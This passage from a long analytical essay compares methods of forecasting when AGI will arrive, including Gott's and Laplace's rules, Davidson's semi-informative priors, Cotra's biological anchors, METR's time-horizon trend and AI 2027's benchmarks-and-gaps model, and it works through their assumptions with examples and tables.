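Progress can still plateau for a long time. In machine translation, about 25 years passed between the 1966 report that ended most American funding and IBM's statistical systems. Translation had far fewer researchers then than AI has now, and the funding cut made the wait longer. Today's AI companies would still have their data centres and many of their staff if progress stopped, though investors might withdraw as the American government did in 1966.

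The pace has also changed when new methods arrived. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander himself identifies two breaks in the trends. The computing power used in the largest training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and the length of tasks AI can complete began to grow faster around 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Both breaks support his view that a new paradigm need not delay AGI. But in both cases the trend sped up rather than continuing at the same rate. Together with the translation case, the two breaks make a wide range of outcomes plausible.

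### More than one missing breakthrough

The forecast also changes a lot if AGI needs several breakthroughs. Suppose they arrive at random, at a constant average rate of one every nine years. The number arriving in nine years then follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so the chance of none is e⁻¹, or 37%. The chance of exactly one is also 37%, and the chance of exactly two is 18%. Subtracting these from 100% gives the middle column of the table.

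| Breakthroughs needed | Chance within nine years if the rate is one per nine years | Chance within nine years if the rate is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 2 | 26% | 25% |
| 3 | 8% | 12.5% |

This model gives 63% for a single breakthrough, rather than Gott's 50%, because it takes the rate as given. A forecaster who has only seen nine years go by doesn't know the rate. The last column extends Sevilla and Erdil's version of Gott's rule to several breakthroughs. The chance falls more slowly there because a quick first breakthrough suggests that the rate is high and that the others will come quickly too.

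Both columns assume a single stream of breakthroughs. If three separate teams each worked on a different problem, and each had a 63% chance of success within nine years, the chance that all three would succeed is 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or 25%. The 8% figure for three missing breakthroughs therefore depends on the single-stream assumption. But in each of these models, someone who is sure that only one breakthrough is missing will be much more optimistic than someone who thinks three are, and they can't tell from elapsed time which of them is right.

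### Counting failed years

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimates the chance of AGI directly rather than the chance of the breakthroughs it might require. He counts a system as AGI only if it costs no more than a human doing the same work. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how many researchers and how much computing power the field has, and that it hasn't yet produced AGI. He then asks how likely this person should think it is that AGI will be developed by the end of 2036.

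His starting point is a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated with the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. After N trials with S successes, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at (S + 1)/(N + 2), as if there had been one extra success and one extra failure before the count began. With 64 years of failure from 1956 to 2020, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66. The chance of failing for 16 more years is

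65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

so the chance of success in that time is 16/81, or about 20%. Gott's rule gives 16/(64 + 16), which is exactly 20%. The two rules agree so closely because both use almost nothing except the elapsed time.

Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. It falls to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if it lasts a month.

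He therefore chooses a more realistic chance of success for the first year, 1/N. In his preferred version, the chance for the next year after n failures is 1/(N + n), and the chance of success at some point in the next m years is:

m/(N − 1 + n + m)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. With a first-year chance of 1/300, 64 years of failure and 16 years to go, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. The 64 failures lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from its absence after a few decades. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036, and that a forecast much below 5% has to rest mainly on how hard AGI seemed at the start.

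### Choosing the starting assumptions

The forecast therefore depends heavily on the first-year chance, which Davidson estimates from reference classes, groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some way. The class he finds most informative is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. An optimistic reading gives a first-year chance of 1/50 and a 12% chance of AGI by 2036. But the list leaves out projects that failed, and a more cautious reading gives the 1/300 he prefers. Notable mathematical conjectures have had about a 1/170 chance of being settled in any given year, though he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He considers all these arguments fairly weak and accepts any first-year chance from 1/1000 to 1/100 as reasonable, which gives a forecast between 1.5% and 8.9%.

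The starting date matters less once the first-year chance is low. If the count starts in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, the 4.2% rises only to 4.8%. Under Laplace's rule, the same change raises the forecast from 20% to 43%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have tried to automate their work since then, would reduce Davidson's 4.2% to 0.22% if every year counted equally. A year in ancient Egypt brought far less technical progress than a year today, and when Davidson weights each year by economic growth, the early start gives 2.7%.

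The definition of a trial matters more. A trial could be a calendar year, but a field that doubles its staff presumably tries more things each year. Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total research done so far, which raises his central forecast from 4% to 8% because AI research has grown unusually fast. Defining it as a 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest system gives about 15%. After weighing the different versions and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he settles on 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

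A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a guide to the method, objected that a "first trial" has no clear meaning for AGI and that the framework is useless. Davidson argues that the formula is a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might take, without claiming that research is literally a series of coin tosses. He also argues that other reasonable ways of spreading the probability would give similar results.

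A more serious limitation, which Davidson acknowledges, is that the method leaves out by design how close today's systems are to AGI. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the formula with N = 300 and 70 failed years gives it a 2.6% chance of arriving in the following ten years. The six years in which language models went from GPT-3 to gold-level results at the Mathematical Olympiad count only as six more failures. He intended his result as a starting point for forecasters to revise in light of such evidence.

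He also considers the possibility that AGI requires several separate achievements. With two achievements, the chance by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4%, and with 100 it rises to 6.9%. It rises because he keeps the chance of AGI in the first hundred years of research fixed. Needing several achievements makes very early success less likely, which moves probability into later decades. The table above appears to show the opposite because it assumes that two or three achievements are certainly still to come, while he makes no assumption about how many are still missing, and by 2020 perhaps only one was. A forecast depends much more on how many achievements remain than on how many were needed in 1956.

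### Brains and evolution as yardsticks

In her 2020 "biological anchors" report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it might take to train a system with human-level abilities. She then forecast how much computation would be available each year and looked for the date when there would be enough.

The anchors are biological facts used to estimate how much computation could be enough. In the figures Davidson uses, a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. Over the first 30 years of life, or about 10⁹ seconds, this comes to 10²⁴ operations, only about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra based her other anchors on training a neural network comparable in power to the brain. Such a network would need more training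 to learn to plan over weeks or years than over seconds. She combined the anchors into a weighted average.

The evolutionary anchor allows for unknown obstacles without naming them. A brain shows that 10²⁴ operations can be enough for a system with the right design, but evolution had already produced that design. Evolution started without one, so a similar search with as much computation might also find whatever researchers are missing. This isn't guaranteed, because the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world in which the animals lived and died.

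In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for AGI from the early 2050s to about 2040, and attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion rather than new events.

According to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Yudkowsky didn't trust the anchors and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. He reasoned that if the current approach would take until the 2050s, people had thirty years to find a better one, so AGI would probably come sooner. This is a good objection to assuming that AGI will need as much computation as today's methods would, but it doesn't give a date, since nobody could say when the better approach would arrive.

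### Which number went wrong

Cotra's calculation allowed for better algorithms, which achieve the same result with less computation. In 2025 John Crox compared her assumptions, and those of a 2023 model by Davidson, with later data from the research group Epoch AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* summarises the comparison. Both models were close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. But they assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch's estimate was 200%, a tripling. They therefore predicted that effective computation, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, when it actually grew by a factor of 10.7.

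Suppose AGI needs 10¹² times the effective computation available in 2020. If effective computation grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, reaching that level would take about 22 years. If it grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, it would take less than 12. An error of a factor of 100 in the target would change the 22-year figure by less than four years. These are not Cotra's dates, because her model was more detailed. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's predicted date for AGI moved to 2030.

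Cotra had warned readers about this number, writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a program from 2012 had halved about every 16 months. That is an improvement of nearly 70% a year, but she assumed slower progress for AGI because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not yet for AGI. Her adjustment was reasonable on its face but went in the wrong direction. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already made the simplest improvements.

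Cotra's uncertainty about the number hardly affected her range of dates. Marius Hobbhahn, who studies AI safety, pointed out that the model used single values for important quantities such as algorithmic progress when it should have used ranges, which probably made it overconfident. By Alexander's account, it gave less than a 10% chance of AGI as early as the typical forecast of 2026. Forecasters can admit that they know little about a quantity and still produce a narrow forecast if their calculation treats it as exact.

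*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that more than 90% of the computation in the evolutionary anchor took place in nematodes, which are tiny worms, and that this suggests the anchor has nothing to do with intelligence. If so, averaging it with other anchors hides the error without correcting it. Counting the worms would matter little if the figure served only as a generous upper limit, but Cotra also gave it weight in her average. Alexander had already argued that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out and that removing them barely changes the date, which defends the result but not the reasoning behind those anchors.

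The two also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new paradigm has arrived. The LessWrong reply estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. It attributes much of the recent progress to models reasoning for longer when they answer, which Cotra's model did not measure. A commenter objects that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace growth in training for long. Alexander considers the change too small to count as a new paradigm. The dispute is hard to settle because forecasters can record almost any new idea afterwards as an improvement in algorithmic efficiency. Effective computation is therefore useful for describing past progress, but forecasters still have to guess how many such ideas are coming.

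Alexander treats Cotra's date as refuted, mainly because most people in the debate now expect AGI sooner, and he notes that the corrected date of 2030 fits current opinion. But agreement between forecasts doesn't show that either is right. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which used a demanding definition of AGI, still gave a median date of 2050. The error about algorithmic progress is better established, because researchers have since estimated that progress from actual systems. Nobody can yet check the anchors this way, because the computation needed for AGI will remain unknown at least until someone builds it.

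## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

Other forecasters extrapolate the time horizon, the length of task a system can complete, which avoids Cotra's uncheckable target. Task length is measured in human working time, so testers can place today's systems on the same scale as a goal such as a month of skilled work. The method assumes that developers will get past new obstacles about as fast as they got past old ones, and it makes no separate allowance for unknown ones.

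### From human times to a horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues first timed people with relevant expertise on the machine-learning problems of RE-Bench, a collection of software tasks called HCAST, and 66 new, shorter tasks. AI models then attempted the same tasks. Models generally succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline for each model:

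chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon is measured in the time a person needs, not the time the model spends, and a model may need only minutes for a task that takes a person all afternoon.

The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. METR's first results put the 80% horizon at roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon, which implies a slope b of about 0.86. With that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours, a 95% horizon of about half an hour and a 99% horizon of under five minutes. The ratio varies between models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that model's first results as 4 hours 49 minutes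 at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph requiring only 50% success doesn't address reliability, which he considers these systems' main problem. A 50% success rate is indeed useless for many jobs. But METR found a similar trend at 80%, and if the two horizons grow at the same rate, requiring 80% only delays reaching each task length by a fixed time. A fivefold difference between the horizons is 2.3 doublings, or about nine months if the horizon doubles every four months. Requiring 99% instead of 50% would add about 31 months, assuming the curve relating success rate to task length holds far from the success rates METR reports.

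In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin makes the more basic complaint that the tasks are contrived and the sample of people is small and biased. He quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work, which includes automatic scoring, no other agents to cooperate or compete with, and few penalties for mistakes. A biased sample affects the length of the horizons more than their trend. If everyone METR timed had been twice as slow as a typical professional, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unchanged. The trend would be wrong if the bias were larger for long tasks than for short ones.

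### How fast the horizon has grown

The table gives the rounded 50% horizons that Lee (2026) lists in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, plus METR's later result for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
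| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months on average, but the rate depends on the period measured. The 2025 paper reported a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The new doubling time was 196 days over the whole series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

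A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. After two years, the faster rate predicts a horizon 22 times as long as the slower one does. The data alone can't settle which doubling time to use, because that depends on whether the cause of the recent speed-up will last.

The newest points were the least certain. METR can locate a model's horizon only if the suite includes enough tasks that the model fails. The suite had only 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, so METR's confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current results, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Faster, Please!'s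 *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes how people on social media were still excited when Mythos Preview reached that limit.

### Exponential or S-curve

No horizon can double forever, so critics often say that the curve is really an S-curve, or sigmoid, which begins like an exponential and then levels off. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander agrees but objects that this doesn't show when the levelling off will begin. His examples of forecasters who predicted it too early include the United Nations, which kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to stabilise, and energy forecasters, who predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would stall.

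Alexander's main example is a paper in which a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's data in early 2026 and forecast that the horizon would soon flatten. By his account, the next model released proved that forecast wrong.

The team had a hard task, because an S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential until it nears its ceiling. At 10% of the ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential it started from. Suppose the horizon has a ceiling of 120 hours and doubles every four months at first. When it reaches 12 hours, the value for Opus 4.6, the exponential would be at 13.3 hours. METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours is far too wide to show the difference. About 13 months later, the S-curve would be at 60 hours and the exponential at 120, so a forecast using the exponential would be wrong by a factor of two, and the error would keep growing.

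The fit is therefore weak evidence about the ceiling. Alexander concludes that the best way to predict a trend is to understand what produces it. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can forecast when an epidemic will slow down. An engineer who knew the limits of ramjets could have forecast where the airspeed record would stop. Alexander challenges critics either to offer such a model of AI progress or to treat the trend as a black box and apply Lindy's law.

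For the second option, he dates the current era of AI to 2019 and gets a 22% chance that the trend will last less than two more years, the same as Gott's rule gives for a seven-year-old trend. He writes that a trend's age should be counted from the last time it changed shape, and he treats this one as unbroken since 2019, but METR's figures suggest that growth sped up around 2024. If it did, the current trend is only about two years old and, by the same rule, has a 50% chance of changing again within two years, in either direction.

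A causal explanation can do better than extrapolating the trend alone. Developers have been moving computation into the trial-and-error training that produced the reasoning models, which may explain the speed-up since 2024. Suppose this training uses 1% of a company's computation and its share grows tenfold each year. After two years it uses all of the company's computation, and from then on it can grow only as fast as that total. If this explanation is right, the horizon should return to slower growth at roughly that point.

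In another explanation, Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to tools around the models, such as code interpreters and programs that check the output. He expects these techniques to work best in areas like coding. If he is right, horizons will be shorter where a program can't check the answer, which METR and the AI companies have since begun to measure. His explanation can't be used to predict when the curve for software will flatten.

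### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November, METR replaced its task suite, which models had outgrown. The new suite, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and emphasises work that matters for AI research. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, according to a report in The Information that Faisal (2026) cites in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

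People who extrapolated the original trend underestimated progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes in early 2025. If the best horizon had then doubled every seven months, it would have been about five and a half hours, roughly a seventh of a 40-hour week, when Astra came out in September 2026.

The result is less useful for choosing between curves. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, a doubling time of four months predicts a horizon of about 40 hours in September, while the S-curve with a ceiling of 120 hours predicts about 33. The result, "about a working week", fits both. The longer tasks also brought a new source of error, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimated rather than measured. If METR's estimates for the longest tasks were twice the true times, one of the recent doublings would not be real.

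The models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, they had to design AI evaluations that METR's researchers could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But Faisal notes that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation design "borderline above the bar", while a year ago every model was "clearly below the bar". Counting only the designs that METR would use hides this improvement. Inferring from these results that machines lack judgement and will go on lacking it would repeat the argument from current failure. There are too few open-ended tasks to fit a trend, however, so nobody can yet say how long models will take to get from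 borderline to useful.

### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI released figures on how often its agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis.

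These rates are far below what METR's graph would lead one to expect. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam converts the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, into METR horizons. At 80% success, the converted horizons are 33 times the one he derives from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the one he derives from Google's, which comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The ratios exceed 100 for AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid progress. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

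Naam attributes the gap to the same selection bias that affects forecasting questions, since tasks that a program can grade leave out most of the messiness of real work.

The size of the gap depends on what Naam compares. The ratios of 33 and 41 compare each company's data with an estimate for the corresponding model. When he instead uses his estimate for the best model available on 1 September, 26.7 hours, the ratios become 133 and 177. Both versions rely on converted index scores, and Naam lists the objection that the index might not be the ideal measure. The gap is smaller with METR's own measurements. The best 80% horizon in the spring was 3.1 hours, about 12 times OpenAI's adjusted 16 minutes. That is still a large gap, especially since OpenAI's October figures include newer models.

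Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks and draw a curve of METR's type through them, we get these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
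|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% figure for October agrees with the one Faisal reports. At 50% success, growth on real research tasks is nearly as fast as METR's, and the slowdown appears only at 80%. The agents improved proportionally more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve and barely moved its 80% point. That point is also far outside the data, at tasks about a tenth as long as the shorter group. Success rates on tasks of 10 to 20 minutes would give a much better estimate of it.

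Another objection on Naam's list is that some tasks may be impossible. A researcher may ask for a result that can't be had, or forget to give the agent access to a file. Such tasks lower the success rate at every task length, and they distort the 80% horizon most. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, repeating the calculation without them would put the October horizon at 33 minutes instead of 16. If 20% were impossible, even a perfect system would complete only 80% of the tasks. The tasks may also have become harder over the year, because people tend to hand over harder work as their tools improve, and this would hide some of the agents' progress.

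Even with these corrections, OpenAI's data are a serious problem for reading METR's graph as a description of ordinary work. When METR announced its measure in a March 2025 blog post, it extrapolated that within five years agents would independently complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. The leading models have reached week-long tasks on METR's suite well ahead of that schedule, but agents at OpenAI still fail at more than half of the research tasks that take people an afternoon.

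### Is Anthropic ahead?

Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't released comparable figures, so he also lists the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of Anthropic after spending 11 weeks with the company's internal data. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) summarises the assessment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's AI had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

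The public evidence for the doubling is a line of test scores that gets steeper. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, explains that the scores of public models alone could also fit steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. The scores of unreleased models make that reading harder to defend. The philosopher Toby Ord replies that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain, and that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for this. METR found other evidence more convincing, but Anthropic had most of it removed from the public version, so outsiders have to take METR's word for the estimate of 80%. That estimate matters most for forecasting because a speed-up caused by AI itself could continue to grow, unlike a gain from one larger training run.

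Naam and the assessment could both be right, since METR measured the speed-up on tasks that are easy to grade. An agent that is unreliable on its own can still speed up research if people can quickly tell whether it has succeeded. With a 46% chance of success per attempt, three independent attempts at a task produce at least one success 84% of the time. One Anthropic researcher told METR that giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked had led to promising directions. In a survey at OpenAI, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. Repeated attempts help less when they all fail for the same reason, and hardly at all when good answers are hard to recognise, as in designing an evaluation.

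### What a gap does to the date

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will complete tasks that take a skilled person a working month, or 167 hours, with 80% success. By the spring of 2026, a model had reached 3.1 hours. Getting to 167 hours requires a 54-fold increase, or 5.75 doublings. If real tasks are 33 times harder in this sense, the starting point is 3.1/33 hours, or under six minutes, and the forecaster must add another five doublings.

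| Assumption | Doublings needed | Months per doubling | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | 5.75 | 4 | 23 months |
| Real tasks, constant 33-fold gap | 10.8 | 4 | 43 months |
| Real tasks, gap of 33 that keeps widening | 10.8 | 8 | 86 months |

A constant gap, even a very large one, adds only 20 months to the forecast, but a widening gap adds much more because it slows every doubling. In the last row, real horizons double half as often as benchmark horizons, so the gap itself doubles every eight months. At the 19 months per doubling that the rough curve gives for OpenAI's tasks at 80% success, AI would be about 17 years from completing a month-long task. If AI-driven research cut the doubling time to two months, even the 33-fold gap would take less than two years to close.

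Both patterns have occurred in other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that time horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system was doubling only about once every 20 months, so it was falling further behind. A test program can check most computer tasks immediately, while testing a driving system requires waiting for rare events on the road. AI research includes both quick experiments and choices of direction that may take months to prove right or wrong, so its horizon may grow at different rates for different parts of the job.

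## The AI 2027 forecast and its allowance for unknown gaps

A forecaster who extrapolates time horizons still has to estimate how much harder real work is than the test tasks. To do this, the scenario AI 2027 lists what a system that had mastered a benchmark would still lack, estimates how many months each gap would take to close, and adds a row for unknown gaps.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027 in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at the leading AI company in early 2027, and systems far beyond human ability follow within the year. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. By publication, that median had moved to 2028. The group kept the earlier dates because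 2027 was still roughly the most likely year in each author's forecast, and because changing them would have taken a lot of work.

### From a benchmark to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimate when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. A company with one could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. People might still choose which experiments to run. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch contributed their own estimates.

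The simpler of the two models extrapolates METR's time horizons. Lifland gives more weight to the other, "benchmarks and gaps", which starts from RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research tasks. The forecasters first estimate when AI will score 1.5, which they think is about what the best human could achieve with eight hours per task. Extrapolating a curve fitted to earlier scores gave a date of 2026, while Lifland's 80% range was September 2025 to January 2031.

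A system with that score would still be solving small, self-contained problems that a program can grade. The forecasters therefore list the further milestones it needs to reach, each of which includes all the earlier ones. They measure each gap in months of progress at the speed of 2024. The table gives their medians, with 80% ranges in brackets.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
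| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Very large codebases | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
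| Other task difficulty gaps | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Even the estimates for the named gaps rely heavily on guesswork. For the third row, Lifland guessed that removing automatic feedback from RE-Bench would add 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real work is even vaguer, then kept only 10% to 50% of the result because the earlier milestones would already have closed much of the gap. He combined the ranges with the language model o3-mini and used its result of 0.8 to 45 months.

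FutureSearch roughly agreed with the others about RE-Bench, so its later date comes from the gaps. As Epoch AI points out, someone can expect AGI late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they may think benchmarks are a poor guide to real ability. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch writes that the third row was the biggest disagreement. If a project takes a person six months, he finds it hard to imagine developers taking much less than six months to build an AI that can do it, since people may need that long to produce training examples or check the results.

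To turn the table into a date, the simulation draws a value for every gap, with high values tending to occur together, and adds them up. It then allows for AI speeding up AI research. Lifland's medians give a rough estimate of the effect. He expected a superhuman coder to make algorithmic research 8.5 times as fast as in 2024, and assumed that algorithms provided half of all progress and computing power the other half. By the time that coder arrived, overall progress would be (8.5 + 1)/2, or 4.75, times as fast. Because the speed builds up gradually, his 42.5 months of progress would take about 22 months. If AI reaches the RE-Bench target around the end of 2026, near the middle of Lifland's range, the superhuman coder arrives in autumn 2028. His full simulation gave a median of December 2028.

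### The row for unknown unknowns

Lifland and Jurkovic's only explanation for their 5.5 and 3 months in the row "Other task difficulty gaps" is "Accounting for unknown unknowns". FutureSearch's entry repeats, word for word, the several paragraphs it gives for the third row. Schwarz later said his top candidate for an unforeseen difficulty was communication between AI agents that have to divide up a project and put the pieces back together. But a difficulty he can name could have its own row, so his example doesn't explain how many months to allow for unknown ones.

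The medians understate how much delay the forecasters were allowing for. Lifland's estimate follows a lognormal curve, which means that the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. With an 80% range from 1 to 30 months, the calculation is:

median = √(1 × 30) ≈ 5.5 months

σ = ln(30) / 2.56 ≈ 1.33

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 13 months

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and the middle 80% of a bell curve is 2.56 standard deviations wide. The mean is more than twice the median because delays of over 30 months, which have only a 10% chance, account for slightly more than half of the mean. Lifland's estimate allows for unknown obstacles that will probably add a few months and could add several years.

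On the same curve, if unknown obstacles have already caused a 12-month delay, the median further delay is about 11 months, close to the 12 that Gott's rule would give. A forecaster who uses this curve should become less optimistic about an early finish as the delay continues.

In the model, however, the row for unknown gaps moves the central estimate by less than three months. Without it, Lifland's medians sum to 37 months instead of 42.5, which the AI speed-up shortens to about 19 calendar months instead of 22. The effect is small because the model applies the same speed-up to work on unknown obstacles as to work on known ones. That could be right for a missing algorithm that researchers can find with quick experiments, but not for a problem like the rare events that delay driverless cars.

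No observation determines how large the allowance for unknown gaps should be, but the history of the list of known gaps offers a rough check. The paper that introduced RE-Bench named four kinds of gap, and Lifland and Jurkovic added two more: company-specific skills, and cost and speed. By Lifland's medians, the additions come to 8.6 months, or 30% of the 28.4 months for the original four. If the longer list is incomplete to the same degree, the allowance should be about 11 months, twice Lifland's 5.5. But the cost and speed gap follows from the definition of a superhuman coder, so the RE-Bench researchers had no reason to include it. Leaving it out reduces the addition to 6%, which would make the allowance about two months. A check that gives anything from two to 11 months neither supports Lifland's figure nor shows that it is wrong.

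### A second allowance, outside the model

The forecasters then adjusted the model's results for whatever they thought it left out. Lifland's median moved from December 2028 to 2030 and Jurkovic's from 2027 to 2028. According to Schwarz, FutureSearch's moved from January 2032 to November 2033. His main reasons were that governments might intervene and that AI companies might have setbacks or not make coding their top priority. Any of these could delay the arrival of an AI with every ability in the table.

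Lifland explained his reason more fully in AI Futures Project's August 2026 update. He had pushed his forecast later because of unknown unknowns, and was glad he had because 2030 now looked more accurate to him than the model's date. This allowance added at least a year, far more than the row in the table. It was also just a judgement. AI Futures Project says the biggest disagreement between Lifland and Kokotajlo about dates, outside the model, comes from "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents is heading.

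Much of what the second allowance had to cover turned out to be errors in the model itself. Lifland revised the model in May 2025 after suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson, and his median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, added eight months. None of the changes Lifland and Jurkovic listed concerned the gaps. A forecaster can therefore carefully list what AI lacks and still be wrong by more than a year because of how the calculation combines the items. Lifland's adjustment happened to be about the right size to correct this error, but one success doesn't show that he can estimate such errors reliably.

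### The critics

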